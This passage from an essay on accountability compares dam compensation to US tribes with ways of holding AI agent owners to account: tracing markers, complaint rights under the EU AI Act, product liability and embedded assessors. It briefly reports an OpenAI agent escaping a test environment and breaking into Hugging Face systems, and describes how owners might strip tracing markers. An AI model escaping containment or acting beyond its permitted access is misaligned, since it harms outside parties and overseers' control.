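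In the United States, tribes had to press Congress and the courts for decades. Congress paid the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara about $12.6 million in the late 1940s for the land that the Garrison Dam would flood, roughly $9.4 million less than they had asked for. In the 1980s a federal advisory committee supported their claim to more. Congress's auditors then calculated that the $9.4 million shortfall would be worth about $52 million by 1990 if adjusted only for inflation, or $149 million if it had earned the interest rate on high-grade corporate bonds, around 7 per cent a year.

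In 1992 Congress chose the higher figure and put $149.2 million from hydropower sales into a fund. The tribes could spend the interest but not the principal. The award nearly tripled because of the interest rate chosen to calculate it, which shows how much a government can save by paying an old debt without proper interest. The money went to the tribes as a whole, and many of the people who had lost their farms had already died.

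The Spokane waited 25 years longer than the Colville for annual payments over the Grand Coulee Dam because they missed a legal deadline. The dam's reservoir flooded land belonging to both tribes, and in the 1940s the Colville received about $63,000 and the Spokane about $4,700. The Colville filed a claim to a share of the power revenue before the deadline in 1951, and in 1994 they settled for $53 million and at least $15.25 million a year. The Spokane had not filed that kind of claim by then, so they had to persuade Congress, which agreed only in 2019. They now receive $6 million a year, rising to $8 million after ten years. At the lower rate, another 25 years of payments would have been worth $150 million.

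In each of these settlements, the government had already known for decades whose land was under water, and it paid when a legislature or court that it could not ignore took up the claim. These tribes and villages were also unusually well organised and had kept a shared identity that let them claim together. Families whom a dam has scattered across several cities would find it much harder to do so.

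### Tracing an AI agent to its owner

People displaced by a dam know which dam flooded them, even if they don't know who financed it. Someone harmed by an AI agent may see only many messages from an unfamiliar account. *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner is hard to find because the victim can see what the agent did but not who ran it. The company that hosts the agent's language model knows which account is paying, but it cannot see what the agent did elsewhere.

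Even a large technology company may be unable to tell whose AI agent has harmed it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and contained it, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. OpenAI had separately found unusual activity in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

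Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves of the evidence. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive marker, such as an invented reference code, in a message or web page that the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its language model, so the code appears in the records of the company hosting the model. The investigator gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company searches its records for the matching account.

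An owner who wants to hide could remove or reword anything that looks like a code. In such cases, the investigator marks the meaning of the text instead, for example with an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs the topic and tone to carry on the conversation, so removing them would make it worse at its task. In tests where owners did not try to evade detection, simple codes identified the right account almost every time.

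This method works only if the agent uses a hosted model, the host keeps records and someone can reach the agent while it is still active. It cannot trace an agent that shut down after sending one harmful message, or one whose owner runs the model on private computers. Victims cannot start a trace themselves and have to persuade an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, to do it. This restriction is justified because a stalker could otherwise use the method to unmask someone, but it makes victims depend again on an institution's willingness to act.

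A much simpler rule would be enough for honest owners. The law encourages human agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so that the other side knows whom it is dealing with and whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have neglected this duty to third parties and should build it into AI agents. The laundry's agent could put the company's name and a reference number on every message it sends. This would help the cleaning agency and the supplier, but not the neighbours woken by lorries, who never receive a message.

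### Notice and the right to complain

Knowing who owns an agent is useful only if the owner has to consider complaints. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, for information about controlling an agent and correcting its mistakes. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for someone to challenge an action and have it reviewed. That document proposed a general way to design AI systems that people can contest and did not describe a working agent. Documents that recognised effects on third parties usually described no procedure for notifying those parties or giving them standing (the right to have a complaint heard).

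Thirty-seven of the documents clearly described logs or similar records of what agents did, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects. Developers need logs to find faults, so it makes sense that they build them first. But a log that only the developer can read doesn't help a passenger whose booking an agent has cancelled.

One person did the classification, and the authors chose detailed technical documents, so the numbers don't show how common complaint procedures are. Some companies may have procedures they haven't described publicly. But a procedure is of very little use to outsiders who haven't been told about it, as the Inspection Panel's small caseload suggests.

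Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. Complainants don't have to be users, get a second person to join them or show that they were harmed, so the barrier is much lower than the Inspection Panel's. The authority has to take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a full investigation or to compensation.

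The authority can act only on breaches of the Act, just as the Panel can find only breaches of the Bank's policies. If the laundry's agent lawfully cancels the cleaners' contract, the cleaners have nothing to complain about under the Act. Most duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now even people affected by those systems have few breaches to report. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. This right would help a rejected borrower but not the laundry's neighbours, because nobody made a decision about them individually.

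### Who has to pay for harm from AI

Unlike the Panel or a complaint under Article 85, a court can order someone to pay the victim. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car will be able to claim from its manufacturer by proving that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without having to prove negligence. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one. It can also order the manufacturer, which holds the logs, to disclose evidence.

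These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost wages on their own, so the cleaners could claim nothing under them. If an assistant revealed a worker's illness, the worker would have to rely on privacy law, unless the disclosure caused a recognised psychological injury. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Such claims now depend on each country's ordinary law.

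In the United States, one case has tested whether outsiders can sue the company that makes an AI system as well as the one that uses it. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and that its screening tools discriminated against him. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. Mobley knew whose software he was dealing with, an advantage that many outsiders lack.

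Lawsuits work best for large losses that are easy to trace. If an agent costs 10,000 people $200 each, the total is $2 million, but few of them would pay a lawyer to recover $200. They would need a group action or a regulator that acts for them. Liability can still protect people who never sue, if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. It will do little to prevent harms that companies expect nobody to trace to them.

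### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to let independent investigators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

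The assessors at Anthropic have some advantages over the Inspection Panel. They are already inside when a problem arises, whereas the Panel has to wait for a complaint and then for the board's permission. They may also discover harms that no outsider could have noticed. Unlike bank examiners, however, they have no legal power. The companies invited their assessors and, at least at OpenAI, agreed with them on what to examine.

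Outsiders have no part in these agreements. The cleaners could write to METR about an agent running on one of Anthropic's models, but nothing in the announced arrangements obliges METR to investigate or Anthropic to repair anything. Outsiders can start a lawsuit or an Article 85 complaint themselves, but they need someone else to start a trace or an assessor's inquiry.

A company could change this by adding one more clause to its agreement with the assessors. If two or more people presented evidence that one of the company's models had harmed them, the assessors could examine the records and publish whether the company had followed its own rules. Customers who build agents on the model would have to tell the people they affect about this option. Even then, outsiders would have little more than the Inspection Panel offers, because a finding against the company would not oblige it to repair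 the harm. To secure repair, the agreement would also need to require the company to set aside money and let someone else decide when to pay it out.
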